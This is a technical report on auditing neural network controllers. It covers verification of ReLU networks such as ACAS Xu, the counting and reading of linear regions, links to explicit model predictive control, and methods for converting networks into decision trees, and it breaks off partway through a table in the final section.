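# Auditing neural network controllers: inspecting and verifying piecewise-linear, mixed-activation and evolved networks

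## What is a neural network controller, and what does an audit of one involve?

A controller is a function that maps the measured state of a system to an action. A thermostat is a simple controller that maps a temperature to "heating on" or "heating off". In a neural network controller, a neural network computes the function. Engineers call the system that receives the action the plant, whether they mean the physical machine or the equations that model it. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) traces work on neural networks in control back to the 1960s. Recent applications include autonomous vehicles, robot arms and power grids.

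Controller and plant form a loop. A sensor measures the state, the controller turns the measurement into an action, the action moves the plant to a new state, and the sensor measures again. In the notation of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one turn of the loop is

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

where xₜ is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is the plant.

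One example is an adaptive cruise control in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the record of a yearly exercise in verifying such loops. The network receives five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap to the car in front, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed. Every tenth of a second, it returns an acceleration, which changes the distance and speeds it receives next. Everett regards the loop as harder to analyse than the network alone because of this feedback. If an analysis can only estimate the network's output roughly, the imprecision carries into the next input and grows with every step.

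### The network and where its weights come from

The networks in question are mostly feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers and never return to an earlier one. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result. For a whole layer at once, with the weights in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, the output is σ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input and σ is the activation function. The last layer usually stops at the weighted sum. Three activation functions matter most here:

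- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))
- sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped curves, with tanh running from −1 to 1 and sigmoid from 0 to 1. Without activation functions, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a constant. Activation functions let even a tiny network compute a nonlinear function. For example, two ReLU neurons that receive x and −x compute the absolute value of x when their outputs are added. Larger ReLU networks likewise divide the input space into linear regions, with one affine formula on each.

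Gradient descent is one of two procedures for finding the weights that come up repeatedly in this report. It starts from random weights, measures the network's error on a batch of examples and uses calculus to work out how the error would change with each weight. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the measurement and adjustment many thousands of times.

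An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks and scores each on how well it controls the plant. It then discards the worst and refills the population with randomly altered copies of the best. Because it needs only the scores and no derivatives, it can change the wiring as well as the weights. The NEAT method, for example, adds neurons and connections.

An engineer who writes a conventional control program can say what each line is for, and a reviewer can check the line against that purpose. Training and evolution instead produce a list of weights that scored well, without recording a reason for any of them.

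### Three things an auditor may want

An auditor may inspect a controller to learn why it acts as it does, including which inputs matter, what the neurons respond to, and what rule the weights implement.

An auditor may instead want proof of an open-loop property, which is a statement about the network's outputs for a given set of inputs, with the plant left out. An example is "If the obstacle is closer than ten metres, the network never outputs a positive acceleration."

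The auditor may instead want proof of a closed-loop property, which is a statement about what the controller and plant do together over time. Passengers in a car usually care about properties of this kind, such as "the car never hits the obstacle".

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) showed this with a small experiment in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They trained a neural network to play a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of a box has to keep a bouncing ball from falling out. They then trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no threshold tests, to imitate the network. The tree had 31 nodes, few enough to read on one page. It also played perfectly in testing, surviving for the maximum of 250 time steps.

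Next they tried to prove that the tree never loses. The box is 20 units high and they assumed a vertical ball speed of at least 1 unit per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half must either return there or fall out within 40 steps. Checking 40 steps from every such starting state is therefore enough, because the same argument applies again each time the ball returns. They wrote this check as a logical formula and gave it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. Z3 found a losing game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it.

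Bastani and colleagues worked back from that game to find a region of states in which the tree took a clearly bad action. They found that they could fix the problem either by adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region, or by making the paddle one unit longer. For each repair, they used Z3 to confirm that no losing game remained.

The tree is the same function with the longer paddle as with the shorter one, so a person reading it would learn the same things in both games, and its open-loop properties are also the same. Yet it can lose one game and can never lose the other. Neither inspecting the controller nor proving its open-loop properties can therefore establish a closed-loop property without also accounting for the plant.

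A true closed-loop property doesn't imply a true open-loop one either. With the longer paddle, the closed-loop property is true because the tree's bad choices don't make it lose, but the open-loop statement "in this region the tree picks the safer action" is still false. Readability didn't make that statement true, since the tree was just as readable with its bad branch as without it. A proof of either kind of property also need not explain the controller's behavior; for example, Z3's result that no losing game exists doesn't describe how the tree plays.

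### The recurring case: ACAS Xu

Most methods in this field have been tested on neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers first computed the right advice for each situation offline and stored it in a lookup table. The table took more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made an early prototype of these networks the standard test case for verification.

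There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, arranged in six layers of 50, which comes to about 13,300 weights and biases. Each takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians from the aircraft's own heading
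- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score.

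Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have, and these are still in use. The 2026 round of the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, used them to make 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds on each. Property 3 is typical. In words: if the intruder is straight ahead, close and coming towards the aircraft, the network does not advise carrying on. As inequalities:

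if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s_COC > min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR)

where s_COC is the score for clear of conflict and the other four are the scores for the turns. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which they applied it.

This is an open-loop property, and proving it falls far short of guaranteeing safety. The two aircraft are flying almost directly at each other with a combined speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, and they are at most 1,800 feet apart. They meet in under a second, during which a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about thirty feet. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) follows the usual definition of a near mid-air collision, which includes aircraft at the same altitude within 500 feet of each other horizontally. So if the aircraft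 are level with each other, every encounter that property 3 covers ends in a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises. The proof is still useful because it rules out a gross error in the network. Checking whether the system keeps aircraft out of such situations requires a closed-loop analysis, and Bak and Tran found that it does not always do so, even with perfect sensors and instant obedience to every advisory.

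### Why testing is not enough, and what a proof has to be

Instead of proving a property, an auditor can test the controller on many inputs. For a network on its own, one input with a wrong output disproves the property. But passed tests cover only the inputs tried, and the states of a physical system form a continuum. A grid with 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has ten billion points and still leaves gaps between them. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five 32-bit numbers allow up to 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48, which is too many to test.

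Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that the networks contain no faulty behaviour. Bak and Tran later measured how much a test of that size can miss. They simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters from random starting states, a hundred batches with the aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred with their relative altitude changing. At the same altitude, a batch turned up 17 near mid-air collisions on average. With changing altitude the average was 0.07, or about seven in 150 million runs. Most batches of 1.5 million would have given the second case a clean record, although the failures were there to find. (Rounding every input to a short list of values before it reaches the network changes the picture, because then someone really can run them all. Bak and Tran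 build their own method on this idea.)

Verification replaces the sample with an argument that covers the whole set. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form of an open-loop problem: for a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, show that

x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

For property 3, X is the set of encounters that satisfy the inequalities on the inputs, and Y contains every list of five scores in which the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. A counterexample is an input in X whose output is not in Y. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a claim that none exists may be as hard as the original problem.

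A verifier is a program that attempts such problems. A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a genuine counterexample, never "unknown". All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but many are incomplete because that makes them faster. Suppose a property requires an output of at most 1, and the true maximum over X is 0.9. A fast method that bounds the output loosely might prove only that it stays below 1.2. That bound is correct, so the method is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the property holds. A complete verifier may take too long in practice. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues is complete, but it ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks for one of the ten properties.

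For an auditor, an unsound verifier is much worse than an incomplete one, because it can certify a dangerous controller, while an incomplete one only wastes time. The competition's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 with at least one wrong answer, counting claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the worst tool had 955. A proof that a method is sound does not rule out bugs in the program that implements it.

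## What does a piecewise-linear network compute, and how many pieces does it have?

A ReLU network computes only finitely many affine formulas, which makes it more feasible to prove a property for infinitely many inputs. Anyone who has the weights can write out the formula that applies at a given input. However, there can be so many formulas that the proof is still difficult.

### From weights to formulas

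Take a network with two hidden layers:

u = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the state, u is the action, and σ applies ReLU to every neuron in a layer. At a given input, each neuron is either on (its weighted sum is positive) or off (its output is zero). The activation pattern lists which neurons are on.

Now fix one pattern. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for each one that is off, and let D₂ be the same for the second layer. For every input with this pattern, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying by D₁ or D₂, so

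u = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

This contains no nonlinear function any more. Multiplying it out gives

u = W_r x + b_r

W_r = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b_r = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

where r labels the region. Multiplying W₂ by D₁ zeroes the weights that leave the inactive first-layer neurons. In words, then: fix the pattern, zero the weights leaving every neuron that is off, and multiply the matrices.

The same pattern determines where the formula applies. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b is on where w·x + b > 0 and off where w·x + b ≤ 0. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the weighted sums in the second layer are also affine in x, so each second-layer neuron adds another linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope if it is bounded. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) give the formula for any number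 of layers in their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. They also point out that the formulas of neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary, so the output never jumps.

In an ACAS Xu network, 300 inequalities, one per neuron, define each region. Within a region, the network's output follows a formula with only 25 coefficients and 5 constants, a tiny fraction of the numbers that specify the whole network.

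A toy controller with one input and two neurons shows all of this at a size that fits on a page:

u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Two neurons allow four conceivable patterns:

| Neuron with input x | Neuron with input x − 1 | Where it happens | Output u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 1 | −2x |
| on | on | x > 1 | −2x + 2(x − 1) = −2 |
| off | on | nowhere | none |

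The last pattern would need x ≤ 0 and x > 1 at once, so only three of the four occur. If x is how far a cart has drifted to the right, the controller pushes back in proportion to the drift, up to a maximum force of 2, and does nothing about drift to the left. (How much a person can learn by reading larger controllers this way is a separate matter.)

### Other piecewise-linear activation functions

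The derivation hardly changes for piecewise-linear activation functions other than ReLU. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant ε instead of zeroing them, the diagonal matrices contain ε where they had 0. For the absolute value, they contain −1 there. For hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, they contain a 0 for each clipped neuron, and a constant of 1 or −1 is added to give that neuron's output. A maxout neuron computes k weighted sums and outputs the largest, so its part of the pattern records which sum was largest.

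| Activation function | Formula | Corners | States per neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 | 2 |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise εz | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute value | z if z > 0, otherwise −z | 1 | 2 |
| Hard tanh | z, clipped to [−1, 1] | 2 | 3 |
| Maxout | max(z₁, …, z_k) | up to k − 1 along a line | k |

Ten ReLU neurons, with two states each, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns, and ten hard tanh neurons, with three states each, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. How many patterns actually occur depends more on the number of corners in the activation function. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that, with random weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is roughly proportional to the number of neurons times the number of corners. Replacing ReLU with hard tanh, which has two corners instead of one, should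 therefore about double the number of regions, while replacing it with leaky ReLU or the absolute value should leave the number about the same.

### What counts as a piece

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has three activation patterns, because one neuron is on for positive x, the other is on for negative x, and neither is on at zero. But the function it computes is just x, a single straight line. So the network has three pieces if we count activation patterns and one if we count the linear pieces of the function.

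In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six conflicting definitions of a linear region in use, and traced minor errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. Counting activation patterns always gives the largest number or ties for it, and counting distinct affine functions gives the smallest. A verifier that splits its problem by activation pattern may have to work through the larger number of cases.

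Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. This means that no method can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two hidden layers, and under the four definitions that depend only on the function, even deciding whether a network has more than one piece is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere except in tiny boxes around any assignments that make the formula true. Deciding whether this network has more than one piece is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true. For deeper networks, even a rough approximation of the count is intractable in the worst case, under similar assumptions. Several exact algorithms can still count the pieces of particular small networks.

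### How many pieces there can be

With one hidden layer, the geometry is simple. Each neuron switches on or off across a flat boundary (a point if there is one input, a line if there are two), and the pieces are what remains after making all the cuts. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven parts, not eight. In general, m neurons and n inputs give at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For the toy controller this is 1 + 2 = 3.

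Depth changes the picture because a later layer can cut each existing region differently. Seen from the input, the boundary of a second-layer neuron is a line that bends wherever it meets a boundary from the first layer. To see how far this can go, take a layer of two neurons that computes

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If T(x) is fed into a second copy of the same layer, that copy receives every value from 0 to 1 while x covers the first half of its range, so its output makes a complete rise and fall. It makes another while x covers the second half. The two layers together therefore have four pieces, and every further layer doubles the number. Ten such layers have 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons with one input can have at most 21.

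Huchette and colleagues trace the history of these constructions. Pascanu and colleagues gave the first lower bound on the maximum number of pieces for deep networks in 2014. Montúfar and colleagues improved it the same year by showing that a layer of n neurons can fold its input n times, so that L layers give n^L pieces on a line. In 2018 Serra and colleagues showed that the same neurons can make n + 1 folds. They also tightened the upper bounds by accounting for a bottleneck. In a region where only one neuron of a layer is on, the next layer receives a single varying number, and two neurons can cut its range into at most three parts rather than four.

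An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. By Montúfar's construction, some choice of weights gives a network of this shape at least 2.4 × 10³¹ regions, and Serra's construction raises that to 2.6 × 10³². The upper bounds limit any network of this shape to about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions. The same 300 neurons in a single layer could produce at most about 2 × 10¹⁰.

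### How many there usually are

Networks reach these maxima only with very specific weights. A known sawtooth network has 2ⁿ teeth with only 3n + 4 neurons, but most of the teeth disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases.

They explain this by considering one neuron at a time. As the input moves along a line, a neuron adds a new piece each time its weighted sum crosses zero. To add many pieces, the sum has to cross zero many times, which requires very large or very well coordinated weights. Random weights are neither, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of pieces, and the total along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of exponentially with depth.

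They checked this on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, counting regions along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the count was close to one region per neuron. Over 20 passes through the data, it dipped and recovered but stayed near its initial value, although the networks reached 95 to 98% accuracy.

A companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extends the result from lines to whole volumes of input space. With N neurons and n inputs, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of regions per unit of volume by

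(T·N)ⁿ / n!

where T is a constant that depends on how steep the neurons' responses are and how widely the biases are spread. Depth does not appear in it. They expect the average total over the whole input space to be at most about Nⁿ/n!, the value for a single layer, and on two-dimensional slices they did find about N²/2 regions. The number stayed in that range even when they trained networks to memorise random data, a task on which extra regions ought to help.

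For random weights in the ACAS Xu shape, Nⁿ/n! is about 2 × 10¹⁰ pieces, some 22 orders of magnitude below what the shape allows. That is still a large number, and it grows quickly with the number of inputs. The theorem also needs T to stay bounded, and Hanin and Rolnick say that nothing guarantees this during training. The evidence that it does comes from experiments on networks trained by gradient descent on images. This doesn't establish that T stays bounded for controllers, and it is even weaker evidence for evolved ones.

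### The pieces that a controller passes through

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on controllers in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Reinforcement learning trains a controller (a "policy") by trial and error, using a reward for good behaviour. The researchers suspected that training would make the regions finer in the parts of the state space the controller visits often, because finer regions allow finer control.

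They used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm to train networks to move four simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. For each body they trained networks of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 ReLU neurons in one to four hidden layers, for two million time steps from five random starts. They chose the sizes so that every network could learn its task, but the results varied a good deal. The final total reward on Walker, for example, ranged from 683 to 6,066.

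HalfCheetah has 17 inputs, and by the formula for a single layer, the one-layer network of 192 neurons can have about 10²⁴ regions, which is too many to count. Cohan and colleagues therefore counted regions along trajectories, the sequences of states that a controller goes through in one run. They joined each state to the next with a straight segment and found exactly where the segment crosses from one region to another. Along a segment, the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron is affine, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point that is easy to compute. These points cut the segment into parts. Within each part, the second layer's sums are affine too, so the same step can be repeated layer by layer. The count includes regions that lie between two successive states, in which the controller never has to choose an action.

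From this they computed the total number of crossings, the number of different regions, and a density, which is the number of crossings divided by the number of neurons and by the trajectory's length. They measured these during training along both a *fixed* trajectory, recorded from the finished controller, and the *current* trajectory of the controller at that point in training.

On HalfCheetah, crossings along the fixed trajectories rose gradually by about 50% over training, and the other bodies gave similar results. The density of crossings divided by the number of neurons agreed to within about 30% across networks, and was slightly higher in deeper ones. The number of crossings along the current trajectories started near zero and climbed to a plateau, but these trajectories grew longer as the bodies learned to move, so the density fell.

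Cohan and colleagues also measured density along trajectories produced by random actions, which go where the trained controller does not, and found it in the same range as along the controller's own trajectories. Along random lines through the origin, the number of pieces hardly changed during training, as in the digit networks. They concluded that a trained controller's complexity comes mainly from fine-tuning the function it started with, not from a large growth in the number of pieces where it operates.

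A second algorithm, soft actor-critic, gave very different densities early in training and similar ones later. A lunar landing task, which lacks the repeating cycle of a gait, showed the same gradual rise along fixed trajectories. The pattern did not hold for behaviour cloning, in which a new network learns to copy the recorded actions of a trained one. Cohan and colleagues tuned the copies to earn about the same reward as the originals, but the copies crossed clearly fewer regions and their density did not rise with training. Two controllers can therefore perform about equally well with quite different numbers of pieces. The copies also started from a different kind of random weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training method or the starting weights made the difference.

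A run of the controller passes through a number of regions roughly proportional to the number of neurons, which is encouraging for an audit. But a proof must also cover the states around the recorded trajectories, where the number of regions again grows steeply with the number of inputs.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) counts patterns for a different purpose. It translates trained ReLU controllers into decision trees whose tests are linear inequalities, with one level for each neuron. A tree 32 levels deep could have over four billion leaves. To estimate how much of the tree matters, the paper counts the patterns that occur in 100 runs and takes log₂ of that count as the depth that would remain after pruning the rest. This estimate reflects only those 100 runs, and a leaf that none of them reached may still apply in some state that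 the controller encounters later.

### A form that control engineers already knew

Control engineers were already familiar with controllers that use a different affine formula in each region. They often build one by designing a simple controller for each operating condition and switching between them, which is called gain scheduling. Model predictive control (MPC) also produces such controllers. It uses a model of the plant to predict several steps ahead, finds the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective function while respecting all limits, applies the first action, and starts again at the next step.

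Bemporad and colleagues showed in 2002 that if the model is linear, the objective is quadratic and the limits are linear inequalities, the best action is a piecewise-affine function of the state. If we know which limits are binding, we can find the optimum by solving linear equations, and the solution is affine in the state. The set of binding limits therefore determines which affine formula applies, as the activation pattern does in a ReLU network.

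The toy controller's output, for example, is the solution of a small optimisation problem: choose the u closest to −2x, subject to −2 ≤ u ≤ 0. The upper limit binds for x ≤ 0, the lower limit binds for x > 1, and neither binds in between. The two limits can't both bind at once, which corresponds to the pattern that never occurs.

*End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) uses the same correspondence on a harder task. It writes a one-hidden-layer ReLU network as an optimisation problem of this type and trains the result to swing a pendulum on a cart from hanging to upright. Different constraints bind in different regions of the state space, and each combination of binding constraints gives its own affine law.

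In *explicit* MPC, engineers solve the optimisation problem in advance for all states and store the regions and formulas in a table. The machine then only has to look up its region. The drawback is size, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps of prediction and with the number of limits. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved that ReLU networks can represent any such table exactly. Their argument goes in three steps:

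1. Treat each output separately, and write it as the difference of two convex piecewise-affine functions.
2. Write each convex function as the maximum of its affine pieces.
3. Compute each maximum with a ReLU network that is one neuron wider than the number of inputs and has as many layers as there are pieces.

(Depth can be far smaller if width is free. Huchette and colleagues cite a theorem of Arora and colleagues that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers suffice for any continuous piecewise-affine function of n inputs, so three are enough for five inputs.)

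For example, Karg and Lucia split a five-region table for a small oscillator into two convex functions with three pieces each. They then trained a separate network for each function, three neurons wide and three layers deep, until the largest error was below 0.001, which they counted as exact.

For bigger tables, they used networks that only approximated the table. One table, for two masses connected by springs, had 2,317 regions and took up 691.9 kilobytes. The network that replaced it had six layers of six neurons, took up 1.93 kilobytes, and needed 1.5% longer on average to bring the masses to rest. For a pendulum on a cart, a 4.77-kilobyte network replaced a 444.7-kilobyte table with 1,638 regions and took 3.8% longer.

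An approximation loses the guarantee that came with the table. In 10,000 test runs of each system, the number of starting states from which the network stayed within the limits was 97.7% of the exact controller's number for the masses and 95.1% for the pendulum. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives network sizes that suffice for a chosen accuracy. Unlike the sizes for exact representation, these do not depend explicitly on the number of regions. But the theorem guarantees only that an accurate enough network of that size exists, so the accuracy of a particular trained network still has to be verified on the network itself.

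## What can a person learn by reading the linear pieces?

Within one linear region, a ReLU controller is a linear feedback law plus a constant, u = W_r x + b_r. Each entry of the matrix W_r gives the change in one action for a unit change in one measured quantity. Control engineers know how to read such a matrix, which they call a gain.

Take a cart with position p and velocity v, whose controller sets its acceleration u every tenth of a second. With p′ and v′ for the values one step later, the plant is

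p′ = p + 0.1v

v′ = v + 0.1u

Suppose the network's formula in the region around p = v = 0 is u = −2p − 3v. Both signs are correct because the controller should push back against drift and motion. A positive coefficient on p would push a drifting cart further away. The size of each coefficient shows how much a sensor error changes the action, so an error of 0.1 in the velocity reading changes it by 0.3. Stability can be tested by substituting the formula into the plant, whose second line becomes v′ = −0.2p + 0.7v. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix (the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink at each step) are 0.8 and 0.9. Both are below 1, so small disturbances die out. If the network had learned u = −2p instead, the eigenvalues would have a size of about 1.01, and the cart would oscillate with slowly growing swings. For any plant of the form x′ = Ax + Bu, the matrix to test is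 A + BW_r.

If the controller picks an action by comparing scores, only the differences between rows of W_r matter. In an ACAS Xu network, subtracting the row for "strong left" from the row for "clear of conflict" shows how strongly, and in which direction, each of the five inputs shifts the choice between those two advisories.

The stability test applies only if the resting point lies inside the region, and only to disturbances too small to push the state out of that region. Other regions can have different gains, and a system that switches between individually stable gains can still be unstable. One piece may also reveal little about the rest of the controller. An engineer who reads the gain that balances the upright pendulum in *End-to-end QP-based policies* can't infer from it how the controller swings the pendulum up.

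### An exact explanation for each region

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this kind of reading into a general method called OpenBox. They designed it for classifiers, but the steps are the same for a controller:

1. Run an example through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. If the pattern is new, multiply out the matrices and store the formula, together with the inequalities that bound the region.
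3. Delete the redundant inequalities, whose boundaries never touch the region.
4. Read the coefficients of the formula as the reasons for the output, and the coefficients of the remaining inequalities as the reasons why this formula applies.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples. The list describes each of its regions exactly, but it omits any region that no example has reached. For a controller, the examples would be states from recorded runs, and the first state in a new region would add an entry.

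Chu and colleagues tried OpenBox on small networks. One with 22 hidden ReLU neurons, trained on 20,000 points in a plane, had 266 patterns out of about four million conceivable ones. Two others, with ten hidden neurons each, classified small pictures of clothing. The one that told ankle boots from bags had 78 patterns, and the one that told coats from pullovers had 23.

LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. In a comparison on 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the network's outputs exactly, as it must. LIME's simple models did not, and some of their "probabilities" fell outside 0 to 1. OpenBox was also more consistent. For about half the images, it gave the same explanation as for the most similar other image, because the two shared a region.

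But exact explanations were not always readable. When Chu and colleagues drew the coefficients as pictures, the pictures for boots and bags highlighted sensible parts, such as the heel of the boot. The pictures for coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, were cluttered. Ordinary logistic regression (a single linear formula) gave a clearer picture for that task, but it classified only 83.9% of test images correctly, compared with 86.8% for the network.

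They removed the clutter by retraining the network with weights that had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Accuracy barely changed, at 86.7%, and the new coefficients highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. The retrained network also put more than 98% of its training images in one region, so that region's formula shows how the network handles nearly all of them. The readability came from the training constraint, and OpenBox only made it visible. The same constraint would not suit many controllers, because a ReLU network with only non-negative weights can never lower its output when an input rises. This rules out even the toy controller of the previous section.

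### From one piece to the whole controller

To follow one run of a controller exactly, a person would have to read the formula for every region it visits. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner that Cohan and colleagues studied, has 17 inputs and 6 outputs, so each region's formula has 102 coefficients and 6 constants. A standard run lasts 1,000 steps. If every step fell in a different region, an exact account of the run would contain 108,000 numbers. One network they trained on this task, with a single layer of 192 neurons, has only 4,614 weights and biases, so the account could be more than twenty times as long as the network. The actual list is shorter because the controller returns to regions it has already visited, which Cohan and colleagues attribute to the repeating cycle of the gait. Small networks can also have many formulas. *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*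 (2020), which compares ReLU networks with the tables of explicit MPC, plots a very small network that splits its input space into many pieces, each with its own affine policy.

A long list might still be easy to summarise if neighbouring formulas were nearly the same. Two regions that share a boundary normally differ in the state of one neuron. Call the region where it is on r and the one where it is off s. Then

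W_r − W_s = a wᵀ

where w holds the rates at which the neuron's weighted sum changes with each input, and a holds the rates at which the actions change with the neuron's output. So the gain changes only in its response to movement across the boundary, and the size of the change is the product of the sizes of a and w. Nothing in the construction keeps that product small. In the toy controller, w = 1 and a = 2 for the neuron that switches on at x = 1, and the gain jumps from −2 to 0.

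Cohan and colleagues counted the boundaries that a controller crosses but did not measure how much the gain changes at each. We therefore cannot tell from their counts whether a thousand pieces are a thousand different rules or slight variations of one rule. If they are variations of one rule, an auditor could merge similar gains into a short but approximate summary.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed grouping regions in roughly this way. They were responding to a difficulty in large networks, where a single neuron often reacts to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But if a direction carried a fixed meaning, making the activity along it stronger should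 not change what the network recognises, and sometimes it does, because neurons in later layers switch on or off. Black and colleagues suggested that the natural unit is instead a group of nearby regions with similar formulas. They derived three predictions and tested them on image classifiers and language models:

- *Groups of similar activation patterns should have a single meaning.* Most groups did. In a language model, for example, one group contained "http" and "https". However, most of the directions that they extracted by a standard method also had a single meaning, across many regions, so this result doesn't favour regions over directions.
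- *Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class.* They were, by a small but statistically significant margin. The difference was absent before training and grew towards the output.
- *When someone scales a layer's activity up or down, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense.* This was only partly true. The boundaries were densest on the way down towards zero, yet the class often changed on the way up, where boundaries were sparse.

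Black and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not yet break a network into parts that a person can understand one at a time, and they are unsure whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For many controllers, the difficulty it addresses is also less serious than the number of formulas. The inputs of an ACAS Xu network, for example, already have names and units, so each coefficient has a clear meaning.

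### Turning the network into a tree

Another option is to rewrite the whole controller in a form that is easier to handle. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a ReLU network that chooses among discrete actions into a decision tree that chooses the same action in every state. They build the tree from the top, and at each node they apply the first of these rules that fits:

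1. If some neuron can still be either on or off, given the tests passed so far, split on that neuron.
2. If every neuron is settled but more than one action could still win, split on which of two scores is higher.
3. If one action always wins, stop and record it as a leaf.

A linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities and which computers solve quickly, determines whether each case is possible. The tree therefore contains only branches that some state can reach, unlike the translation in the previous section, which has a level for every neuron.

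Their example is a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and three actions, whose scores are 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). The resulting tree has three leaves:

| Condition | Action |
| --- | --- |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | first |
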